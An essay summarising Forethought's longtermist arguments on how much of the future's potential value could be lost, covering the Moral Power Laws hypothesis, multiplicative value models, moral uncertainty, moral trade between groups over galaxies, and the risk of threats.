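Irreversible decisions about the future may come while reasonable actors still hold only a small share of its resources. That is alarming only if everyone else gets a small fraction, *b*, of the maximum value from each unit of resources.

There are two main arguments that much of the value is lost. According to the *Moral Power Laws* hypothesis, a few of the things people want are worth vastly more than all the others, and people won't make many of them. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a future that seems wonderful to everyone in it could still lose most of its value because of a mistake.

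### A few things worth more than all the rest

If the Moral Power Laws hypothesis is right, only a tiny share of what people want for its own sake, weighted by how much they want it, has far more moral value than the rest. Future people who divided their resources according to their wants would then spend nearly everything on things of comparatively little value, and might achieve as little as 10⁻²⁰ of potential value.

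One reason to believe this is that the same materials can make very different minds. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, enough for about 430 rats or 285 million nematode worms. People disagree about which would be most valuable, but it would be a coincidence if they were all worth about the same. With a thousand times as many neurons, you could also make a single enormous mind. Human brains didn't evolve to produce as much value as possible, so they are probably not the best use of the neurons, but they are what humans care about.

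The gap could be largest for classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure as possible. Their ideal might be *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure from the resources used. Computers at the limits of physics could use matter about 10²⁰ times as efficiently as brains do, according to an estimate credited to Bostrom. Leaving out everything a brain does besides feeling pleasure would increase efficiency further. If pleasure depends only on computation, which is uncertain, a galaxy of contented humans would have almost none of the value that classical utilitarians think it could have.

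Other moral views can be just as sensitive to detail. Someone who values diversity for its own sake may think a thousand identical objects are little better than one. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures so much higher than others that no quantity of the lower kind could make up for losing them. There may also be a sharp line between systems that are conscious and systems that aren't, in which case a small design error could lose a great deal of value. But a sharp line doesn't by itself make valuable futures rare. If half of the minds people are likely to build are conscious, people lose only half the value.

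Today the mismatch may be modest if only humans count, since people care a good deal about human welfare and technology limits what else they could create. It is already large if animals count. The hypothesis predicts a much larger mismatch later, because technology will give people many more options and their tastes may diverge as they settle different places.

Even if value follows a power law, the loss depends on how steep the law is. Suppose people divide their resources equally among a million things, and the *n*th best is worth 1/nᵏ as much as the best.

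| Steepness (k) | Value of the tenth-best thing | Fraction of potential value reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0014% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.00016% |

Nobody has measured *k*, and we can't infer it from the examples of brains and hedonium. The figure of 10⁻²⁰ also requires that practically nobody wants the best thing. If one billionth of all resources went to it, the future would reach at least 10⁻⁹ of potential value, a hundred billion times that figure. The hypothesis is therefore more believable as a claim about *b* than about F. If *b* is close to zero, F roughly equals the share of reasonable actors, unless they can trade with everyone else.

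### Will people find out what is valuable?

Moral realists think there are facts about what is good that don't depend on anyone's opinion, but the main versions of realism don't guarantee that future people will discover these facts and act on them. Non-naturalists usually think moral facts have no causal power, and so can't cause people to believe them. Naturalists may think we perceive moral facts through a faculty such as empathy, but our descendants might lack it, especially if they are machines. Kantian constructivists think anyone who reasons in a certain way must reach the same moral conclusions, which helps only if future people reason in that way. Even if everyone would agree eventually, they might make irreversible decisions first.

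Antirealists deny that there are such facts, and many think morality comes from our own values. They might object that nothing can be worth far more than people think it is. But people disagree with one another, and each can be wrong about what they would want if they knew more. Forethought suggests that an antirealist can replace the realist's "correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. If future people act on quite different preferences, value is lost by the antirealist's standard too.

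The hypothesis fails on some moral views. If extra happiness matters less and less once there is a lot of it, making happiness more efficiently adds little. The hypothesis would also fail if human brains were close to the best possible source of value, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

The rarity of good futures among possible futures also doesn't imply that they are unlikely. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. The two arguments in this section are about what happens if hardly anyone tries to create the best future.

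### Mistakes that nobody notices

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half of potential value. They ask how likely such a future is if people make no more effort than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about.

They begin with the present, which they think most moral views should regard as a catastrophe. Someone who believes that abortion is killing sees more than 70 million deaths a year. A cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and a socialist sees extreme inequality. For someone who cares about animals, factory farming might cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare. These views can't all be right, but any of them could be, and many people who reject a view don't notice the catastrophe its supporters see.

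Wealth and better technology might fix such problems, so Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. They argue that even this world could lose most of its potential value, because people might get any of several difficult questions wrong, and an answer that is safe on one moral view can be disastrous on another.

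| Question | One possible mistake | The opposite mistake |
|---|---|---|
| How many people should there be? | A small population, if what matters is total wellbeing | A vast population with modest lives, if only lives above some high level add value |
| What rights should digital minds have? | Humans own them and treat them as software | They get the vote, multiply and outvote humans, if human values have special importance |
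| What makes a life go well? | Machines that feel bliss and do nothing else, if knowledge and friendship matter | Rich, active lives that use far more resources, if only experience matters |
| What should happen to other stars? | People settle them all, if untouched nature matters most | People leave them empty, if flourishing lives are better than barren rock |

Attitudes to time could be just as costly. Suppose that in 2100 people count each year as worth 2% less than the one before, and that they are wrong to do so. They would accept a policy that added one unit of value in the next year but removed half a unit in every year from 2300 until the end of a million-year future. With their discount, the loss comes to about 0.44 units. Without it, the loss is almost 500,000. (Moorhouse and MacAskill start the losses in 2250, but those would come to about 1.2 units even with the discount, so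 people would reject the policy.)

People in such a world might have no complaints. The extra people a larger population would have included don't exist to object, and people may design their children to be content with whatever they have. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that we underestimate how far away a great future is, just as people think one more success would make their lives nearly perfect, then want something else once they have it.

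These examples show that large, hidden losses are possible, but not how likely each one is. A society that had ended war and cruelty might also be unusually good at noticing its mistakes.

### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that on many views the value of the future is more like the product of its scores on different questions than their average, so a few mistakes could matter much more. Population size and the average value of a life clearly combine in this way, since a vast number of worthless lives is worth nothing. They think happiness, freedom and diversity may too, so a future of happy and free clones might fall far short of the ideal.

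Suppose there are ten factors and the future scores 0.8 on each. Its average score is 80%, but its value is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11% of the maximum. To be mostly great, it would need about 0.93 on every factor. A single bad score can do as much damage as many mediocre ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.021.

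In the toy model in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, each of N factors gets an independent random score, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average product of the scores is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

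This result depends largely on multiplying the factors together, which makes more sense for some factors than for others. If a society bans one valuable pleasure, friendship there presumably still has value. If some goods add to one another instead, a future that scores 0.8 on each of ten factors could still be worth close to 80%.

### Negative, numerous and correlated factors

A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't fall below zero, but a future could be worse than extinction if, for example, it spread animal suffering across the galaxy. The order of priorities can then change. If quality is −0.1 and scale rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of the future falls from −0.05 to −0.09, so helping civilisation expand does harm. It would be better to estimate good and bad things separately than to allow every factor to be negative, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, and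 cruelty combined with tyranny would count as good. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore.

The average product also shrinks as the number of factors grows. It is below 10⁻²⁰ with 67 factors and far smaller with hundreds. These averages are fractions of a perfect score, whereas Forethought measures futures against the 99.99th centile, which also falls as factors are added. The averages therefore don't show that improving the future is astronomically more important than ensuring that there is one.

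| Number of factors | Average value | Value at the 99.99th centile | Average as a fraction of the 99.99th centile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | 10% |

With 200 factors, the average is about 400,000 times the 99.99th centile, so F would be far above 100%. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* wondered whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. In this model, with enough factors, nearly all of the expected value comes from those futures, so the 99.99th centile is no longer a sensible measure of potential value.

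The philosopher Carl Shulman raises a different problem in the same discussion. If value is so fragile that a civilisation will get many factors wrong, fixing one will still leave most of them wrong. Raising one of ten scores from 0.8 to 1 adds less than 3% of the maximum if the other nine are at 0.8, but 20% if they are already perfect. Shulman concludes that much more is at stake in worlds where people tend to get things right. MacAskill replies that this is a serious problem with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five, and that people could also improve many factors together.

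Moorhouse adds that making the factors more correlated can raise the expected value of the future without improving any of them on average. If all ten factors in a given future shared one random score, the average product would be 1/11, about ninety times as high as with independent scores. Some correlation seems likely, because a society that reasons carefully about population will probably also reason carefully about digital minds. A society ruled by one fanatic might get everything wrong at once, but a future that fails disastrously on all ten factors loses little more value than one that fails disastrously on a single factor.

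### Which moral views are demanding?

How easily the future can miss most of its value also depends on what is valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the futures that might happen without a serious effort to find and create the best one. They call a moral view *fussy* if, on that view, very few of these futures (say, under 1%) would be mostly great, and *easygoing* if many would be.

Linear views with no upper limit are fussy for two reasons. First, a mostly great future has to use most of the resources within reach, which include about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the potential value. Second, a mostly great future has to use those resources in nearly the best way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses are far better than typical ones.

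Their evidence for this is suggestive at most. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. In a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, over half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. These reports suggest that experiences vary a great deal, but they don't show how much value different uses of a galaxy would produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that anyone who is unsure whether a few uses are vastly better should give the possibility some weight, and that this alone makes the best uses much better than typical ones in expectation.

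Linear views are awkward too, because they imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far more valuable than a guaranteed common-sense utopia that never leaves the solar system. Someone could accept this claim about value and still think it wrong to take the gamble, but many people would rather conclude that value has an upper limit.

It matters a lot where that limit applies. If it applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably tiny compared with what exists elsewhere, and a curve that levels off is almost straight over such a small range. Suppose that *x* units of good things in total are worth x ÷ (x + 1,000,000), and that the universe already contains a million units. Adding two units is then almost exactly twice as valuable as adding one. So for humanity's purposes the view is effectively linear, and as fussy as a linear view.

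An easygoing view therefore has to set an upper limit on the value of the difference humanity makes. Such views sometimes rank one gamble above another even though the second gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this a serious problem, and most such views are fussy anyway.

### Counting good and bad things

The reason is that futures contain bad things as well as good ones, and there are two ways to apply the limit. *Joint* counting subtracts the bad from the good and applies the limit to the result, while *separate* counting applies it to each and then adds the two:

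Joint value = v(g − b)

Separate value = v(g) + v(−b)

Here *g* is the amount of good and *b* is now the amount of bad. For illustration, let v(x) = x ÷ (1 + |x|), which never reaches 1 or −1. One unit is a star system's worth of common-sense utopia, or an equally large amount of bad. One good star system is then worth 0.5, just enough to count as mostly great.

| Future | Joint value | Separate value |
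|---|---|---|
| 5 good star systems | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 good and 1 bad | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 10²² good and 1 bad | almost 1 | just under 0.5 |

There are about 10²² stars within reach. If good and bad things are counted separately, a civilisation that filled those stars with good things would fail to be mostly great if just one star's worth were bad. One star is the same share of the total as about four millionths of a cent is of the world's $400 trillion in wealth. If bad things matter more than good ones, or if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, an even smaller amount of bad would be enough to keep the future from being mostly great.

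Joint counting is much more forgiving, but it has a strange result. If a million galaxies of good things exactly balance a million galaxies of bad ones, the future is worth nothing, and adding one happy star system makes it mostly great. A reader proposed avoiding this by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off, since one more star system would barely change the average. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had suggested this kind of view, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look very attractive.

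The same danger applies to any view that limits how good the future can be but not how bad. If the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a chance of just over one in 10,000 of the worst outweighs near-certainty of the best. Limiting how bad the future can be creates a different problem. Near the lower limit, more suffering hardly counts, so a view that counts good and bad separately could approve of creating vast suffering for a little happiness.

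Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. These views do have the costs they describe, but the linear view implies that we should prefer the 0.001% gamble, which is at least as hard to accept as some of those costs. Their survey gives good reason to doubt that any simple easygoing theory is true, but somewhat weaker reason to be confident in a fussy one.

### Uncertainty about which view is right

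Someone who is unsure which of these views is right might try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans for someone who gives equal credence to three versions of utilitarianism. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. In the last two rows of the table, that dystopia is the worst feasible future.

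| | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Cautious plan | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Bold plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999 |

Simple averages give the cautious plan 0.53 and the bold plan about −333. But this assumes that the best future is equally important on all three views, and nothing in the views requires that. The assumption would also have had an odd consequence in the 1920s, when astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to cut the weight of the unlimited view by a factor of more than a billion, just because there was more to gain if that view was right.

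Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer to start from something that two views agree on. The view with no limits and the view with a limit only on good both count suffering linearly, so it is natural to give the worst future a value of −10,000 on both. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the view with no limits. The averages become about 167 for the cautious plan and 1,667 for the bold one, which reverses the ranking. A statistical method that gives every view the same spread of values across possible futures puts the plans almost level, with the cautious plan slightly ahead.

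The methods they find most plausible make the difference between extinction and the best future larger under the unlimited view than under the others, so someone unsure which view is right should lean towards being fussy. They hold this conclusion loosely and mention an objection. If value has no limit, the largest stakes may lie in hypothetical worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. The unlimited view might then have little influence over what we should do in the actual world.

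### People who would lose little

Antirealists can reply to the Moral Power Laws hypothesis that some people might not care what fills distant galaxies, even after ideal reflection. This is a better reply than the claim that nothing can be worth more than people think. Human values developed in response to things on Earth. Someone who learned everything about a single godlike mind and 10⁴⁰ brief flashes of pleasure might still not care which of them filled a distant galaxy. If they still wouldn't care after ideal reflection, they lose almost nothing when others choose. It is hard to know how many people are like this. Some people do change their minds when they think about unfamiliar cases, such as how much the lives of insects matter.

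In the discussion thread, Moorhouse accepts a related position as coherent, in which a person wants their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to avoid anything morally repugnant, and expects to get both. He also warns against seeing a future as bleak because it achieves only a small fraction of its potential value. A future a hundred-thousandth as valuable as the best one could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far.

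Being indifferent between strange futures is different from being unable to compare them. Someone who is indifferent gives them all the same value, so F is high if that value is close to the best. If the futures can't be compared, there may be no fact about what fraction of potential value each reaches, in which case F is undefined. Moorhouse and MacAskill set this possibility aside by considering only views on which every pair of prospects can be ranked. They acknowledge that this is a very substantial assumption. It matters most for the godlike minds and flashes of pleasure on which the largest estimates of lost value depend.

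## Can a reasonable minority secure most of the value?

If other people produce almost nothing of value with their resources, F roughly equals the share of resources that reasonable actors hold. F could still be high if most people became reasonable actors, or if a small group of reasonable actors could trade for the resources they needed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines both possibilities. It considers general agreement about what is good unlikely and is more hopeful about trade.

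General agreement would have to meet a demanding standard. Most people with power would have to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it, which Forethought calls *WAM-convergence* (widespread, accurate and motivational). They would also have to care about doing what is good, whatever that turns out to be, and not only about the causes they already favour. Someone who gives to the poor because she thinks it best, and would switch if she learned that something else was better, cares about the good in this way. Someone who would keep giving to the poor regardless may do just as much good today, but her motive won't guide her in unfamiliar choices, such as what to build in another galaxy.

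A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay were very optimistic about agreement. They thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and creating it.

### Agreement and progress so far

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreeing on them is easy. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences both want people to be healthy. If technology let each create their ideal life, the first might choose uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would think nearly worthless.

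People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government put the Church under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement produced by pressure may not last once the pressure ends.

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. In Forethought's simple model, each person's views wander at random, and the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. This model assumes that reflection has no preferred direction. Optimists deny this. If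 good arguments move everyone's views the same way, reflection could bring people together.

Moral progress might be evidence of such a pull. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women's rights have improved over the past few centuries. According to the World Values Survey, societies tend to become more secular and care more about self-expression as they industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy. If these changes happened because people grew wiser, more wisdom might eventually lead everyone to the right view.

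But people with modern values will always think history has moved in the right direction, because it has moved towards their values. Forethought borrows an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which everyone on a beach at sunset sees a line of light on the water pointing straight at them. Liberal values may also have spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. The Soviet Union could have won the Cold War. Liberal societies may do better economically only while human labour is valuable. Trade also gives countries reasons to hold similar views.

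Values may not even be converging. Forethought cites research by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years on subjects such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia. Forethought has not checked their work, and warns that the results of such studies depend on which values the researchers choose to measure.

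Some moral views also imply that the world has got worse. If American women had kept having at least four children each, as they did until the late nineteenth century, the United States would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian might see the missing people as an enormous loss. Factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. Many groups of people ended their own mistreatment by protesting and organising. Farmed animals can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed to be content with servitude.

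A reader commenting on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), is more hopeful. The reader suggests that people who grow up without poverty or abuse may find it easier to think about ethics, and that a few people who seek moral truth might slowly influence everyone else. Moorhouse replies that rich people already have time for ethics but often spend it on other things, and that false ideas may be more persuasive than true ones. But the reader's argument depends on a weaker assumption than Moorhouse suggests. If truth makes an idea even slightly more persuasive on average, a gradual shift towards true ideas could matter over many generations, provided that nobody makes irreversible decisions first.

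### Better advice and the will to take it

Superintelligent AI systems, meaning systems far more capable than any human, could help people reflect much more than they do now. Each person might run billions of simulations of themselves thinking for millions of years. This would probably clear up most factual disagreements and obvious errors of reasoning.

People would still have to want the results. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. A religious believer or an environmentalist might similarly tell an AI adviser to take their basic commitments for granted. Forethought also imagines someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Few people would change their plans because of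 that suspicion.

An adviser could try to explain the reasoning, but someone who would accept an argument after a million years of thought may not accept it in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. Its impression is that most people today would find the idea of open-ended reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their more reflective self as alien and unappealing.

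### A dilemma about moral truth

Forethought's main argument against expecting general agreement is that if moral realism is true, people may have little motivation to act on the moral facts, and if it is false, they have little reason to end up with the same views.

If moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very strange. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. In that case, people who like their lives as they are may prefer not to find out what morality requires, just as they may avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Other philosophers think someone can believe an act is wrong and not care. In that case, everyone might learn what morality requires and ignore it, just as many people accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

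People have accepted very strange truths in physics, but doing so didn't require them to give up resources as vast as galaxies. The realist half of the dilemma is most convincing where accepting the truth would require sacrifices from the people in power. It gives much less reason to doubt that some people would accept the truth and act on it.

Suppose realism is false, and what is good for each person to promote depends on what they would want after ideal reflection. If one method of reflection were objectively correct, everyone who used it might reach the same answer. But people who doubt that there are objective moral truths will usually also doubt that there is an objectively correct way to reflect. They will disagree about how much to trust their intuitions, how much simplicity matters and how far to move from their current beliefs.

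Even a great deal of moral agreement might not be enough to secure most of the value. Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to decide which experiences count as pleasure, how good each one is and what kind of mind produces the most of it. The pleasures of quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no obvious quality in common. If only a narrow range of possible futures is near-best, a small disagreement about these questions could lose most of the value on either person's view.

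One reply is that everyone is drawn to some mental states and repelled by others, so people could agree to create the most attractive ones. But many people value experiences that are partly unpleasant, such as hard exercise and sad films. Another reply is that after reflection, people may want others to get what they want too. Forethought accepts that this would help, but doubts that people can count on it, since reflection might change them beyond recognition. It compares people who count on it to a six-year-old who is sure that a classmate will be a best friend for life.

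If this is right, it is hard to defend the popular view that humans would agree with one another after reflection, but not with aliens or AI systems. Forethought thinks human nature is too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. Something about the world would have to do so, such as the strength of the arguments or the felt goodness of certain experiences, and this would probably lead aliens and AI systems there as well. This reasoning relies heavily on the target being narrow. If a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one, shared human preferences might be enough to lead people to one of them.

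### Good results that nobody intends

The future might be excellent even if no one tries to make it so. Few people have worked to enrich the whole world, yet it has become much richer, because people who wanted wealth for themselves gained by working and trading with others. If the overall good is the sum of everyone's welfare, people who pursue their own welfare might create most of the value in the same way.

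This could work if anyone who has a good experience can recognize that it is good, so that people who wanted the best for themselves would all discover the same kind of bliss. But the best experiences might require a mind so unlike ours that nobody could have them and remain the same person. People also have no selfish reason to create happy strangers, and they might benefit from creating unhappy servants.

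Some valuable things, perhaps including knowledge, complex life and feats of engineering, are also useful for many other purposes, so people would create some of them whatever their goals. But they would probably create far less of them than people who valued them for their own sake. Someone who reads to be well informed, for example, will own fewer books than a collector who wants as many as possible. Forethought concludes that such side effects could make the future very good compared with today, but probably wouldn't bring it to half its potential value.

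### How moral trade works

Trade requires much less agreement. Forethought considers a future in which a minority of people, but at least one in a million, reach the correct view and want to use most of their resources for good. At today's population, one in a million is about 8,000 people.

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) introduced the idea with the example of two friends, Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty as long as Paul is a vegetarian. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but by making a small sacrifice he gets several hundred dollars a year sent to the poor. Victoria cares less about poverty, but she roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents. Both think the deal makes the world better.

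Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each would then see the two campaign donations as equivalent to a single donation of $500 to their own side. They should both prefer that Oxfam get the combined $2,000 if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

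Some opportunities can't be divided, but people can still trade by drawing lots. Suppose two people would each get 5 units of value, by their own standards, if they worked on separate projects. If they worked together on one project, its supporter would get 10 units and the other person only 4, so the other person would refuse. If they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 7.

People already make such deals. In 1987, the environmental charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia created protected areas in the Amazon in return. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, counts more than 140 similar swaps since. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters exchange votes. In 2000, for example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could agree to vote for Al Gore if a Gore supporter in a safe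 state voted for Nader. But Repledge, a website that planned to take equal donations meant for the two main parties and give the money to charity instead, closed before it made any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

### One per cent of the galaxies

The gains could be far larger in space because people may want very different parts of it. Suppose reasonable actors make up 1% of the population, and everyone starts with an equal claim to each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The reasonable actors have a linear view and care equally about every galaxy. Everyone else mainly wants the Milky Way and would produce nothing that the reasonable actors value with the other galaxies.

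Without trade, the minority gets 1% of its ideal future. But it can offer to trade its 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of the distant galaxies. The majority then gets all of the Milky Way, the only galaxy it cares about, and the minority gets every other galaxy, which is all but one 20-billionth of its ideal future.

Now suppose that the majority also has a linear view, but wants to fill the galaxies with something the minority thinks worthless. Every galaxy one side gains is one the other loses. Neither side can offer something that matters little to itself but a lot to the other, so the minority still gets only 1%.

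Two groups with different values may be able to use resources in a way that both value. Forethought's example is a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which might please both people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom. If such a mixed use gave each side 80% of the value of its own ideal, two groups that each held half of the resources could both go from 50% to 80%. A group with only 1% would gain much less. The majority could already get 99% of its ideal alone, so it would agree to devote at most 5% of all resources to the mixed use. That would give the minority 4% of its ideal.

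| What the other 99% of people want | Minority's result without trade | Minority's result with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the Milky Way | 1% | Almost 100% |
| Mainly the Milky Way, except for 9% who want as many galaxies as possible | 1% | About 10% |
| As many galaxies as possible, with a mixed use worth 80% to each side | 1% | At most 4% |
| As many galaxies as possible, with no useful mixed use | 1% | 1% |

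Small disagreements can therefore be harder to trade over than large ones. Two people who both think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have nothing to exchange. Either could more easily make a deal with someone who cares mainly about the environment. Pelc points out a similar problem in politics today. As more issues line up with party loyalty, opponents find fewer things that only one of them cares about.

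The most favourable case also requires the majority not to care what happens in distant galaxies, but some people do care what strangers do, however far away. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope for successors with radically different values. He thinks the two sides may be able to compromise. But someone who found a galaxy of blissful machines disgusting would want a lot in return for letting others build one.

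### How many people want everything?

The second row of the table uses Forethought's rough guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as among all people.

If all the altruists have linear preferences, the guess implies that a tenth of the population does. The other nine-tenths trade their distant galaxies to the people with linear preferences. If those people divide the galaxies in proportion to what they started with, each group among them ends up with ten times its original share of the distant galaxies.

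The guess may be too optimistic, because both reflection and great wealth might lead many more people to have linear preferences. If half of the population developed them, altruists' share would only double.

Altruists also disagree with one another. If the 1% who are altruists split into ten equal camps that each consider the others' projects worthless, the camp with the correct view starts with 0.1% and ends up with about 1%. So trade can make up for disagreement between altruists and people who are easily satisfied, but not for disagreement among altruists.

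When people bargain may also matter. Today most people would gain a lot from a comfortable and secure life, and might accept a settlement that gave them one and left most of the galaxies to others. Once they are rich, an extra galaxy might be the only thing they still want, and they would have no reason to give up their share. People also don't know yet what they would want after reflection, which could make them more willing to agree on a fair procedure now. But someone who expected to want galaxies later would demand more today for giving them up.

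Trade also puts a rough lower bound on the value of the future, even if the Moral Power Laws hypothesis is true and hardly anyone wants what is most valuable:

F ≥ probability of ideal trade × share of resources that goes to reasonable actors

If ideal trade has a 30% chance of happening and would give reasonable actors 10% of resources, F is at least 3%. If they would keep 1% of resources without trade, that minimum rises to 3.7%. Both figures assume that nobody else creates enough bad things to cancel out what the reasonable actors achieve.

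### Trust and reluctance

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust. Paul has to know that Victoria gives the money, which he can check from her receipts. They could also each leave a deposit that they would lose if they broke the agreement. Paul also has to believe that Victoria wouldn't have given the money anyway. Receipts can't show this, and Victoria may not know herself.

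Forethought expects superintelligent systems to make unbreakable contracts possible and good deals very easy to find. Unbreakable contracts would remove the temptation to break promises, which may be strong for some altruists. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer. But even with unbreakable contracts, there would be no proof of what people would have done without a deal. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop.

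People might also object to any trade that involves their principles. Pelc tested this in two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. He asked about deals between political opponents, such as giving money to a neutral cause instead of to rival parties. Large majorities were open to such deals, although fewer people accepted them over abortion than over party politics. People with stronger views were significantly less willing to trade. Their main worry was that the other side would cheat, followed by discomfort at treating beliefs as something to buy and sell.

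Pelc's results are encouraging about ordinary people but less so about the most committed, who may have the most to trade. People became less willing to trade when Pelc tried to make the idea seem normal by mentioning that members of Congress trade votes. A trade over a modest donation is also very different from one that permanently settles how a galaxy is used.

Ord points out that a trade everyone involved welcomes could still make the world worse, either by harming others or by being bad on the correct moral view, if none of the traders holds that view. He thinks this is unlikely to happen often, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. That is harder to believe if a near-best future is a narrow target, but reasonable actors who trade can at least judge their own deals by the correct view.

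### Threats

The same differences that make trade possible also make extortion possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or she carries out the threat, Bob would probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if no threat is carried out.

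Threats that people do carry out could destroy most of the future's value even if they use few resources. Suppose 2% of resources go to harms that weigh 50 times as much as the good that the same resources could have done. If people use the other 98% perfectly, the total is

0.98 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02

so the harms cancel everything else. If harms and goods weighed the same, the total would be 0.96.

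If harms weigh *w* times as much as the greatest possible goods, and the resources not used for harm achieve a fraction *c* of their potential, the future has no net value when the share of resources that goes to harm reaches c ÷ (c + w). With *w* at 50 and *c* at 1, that share is just under 2%. If *c* is only a tenth, it falls to 0.2%, so much less harm is enough to cancel out the good in a future that is far from ideal.

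Laws already forbid many kinds of blackmail, but they don't forbid every threat that would destroy value, and it may be hard to write a law that does. Forethought isn't sure that all groups would accept such a law or keep obeying it. It says it hasn't studied threats in depth, and that other researchers publish little about them because publicity could make threats more likely.

The table gives Forethought's view of whether trade would lead to a mostly great future. It uses the earlier distinction between counting good and bad things jointly and counting them separately.

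| The correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, joint counting, harms don't weigh much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, joint counting, harms weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, separate counting | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling, harms don't weigh much more | Uncertain | Unlikely without good mixed uses |
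| Value has no ceiling, harms weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

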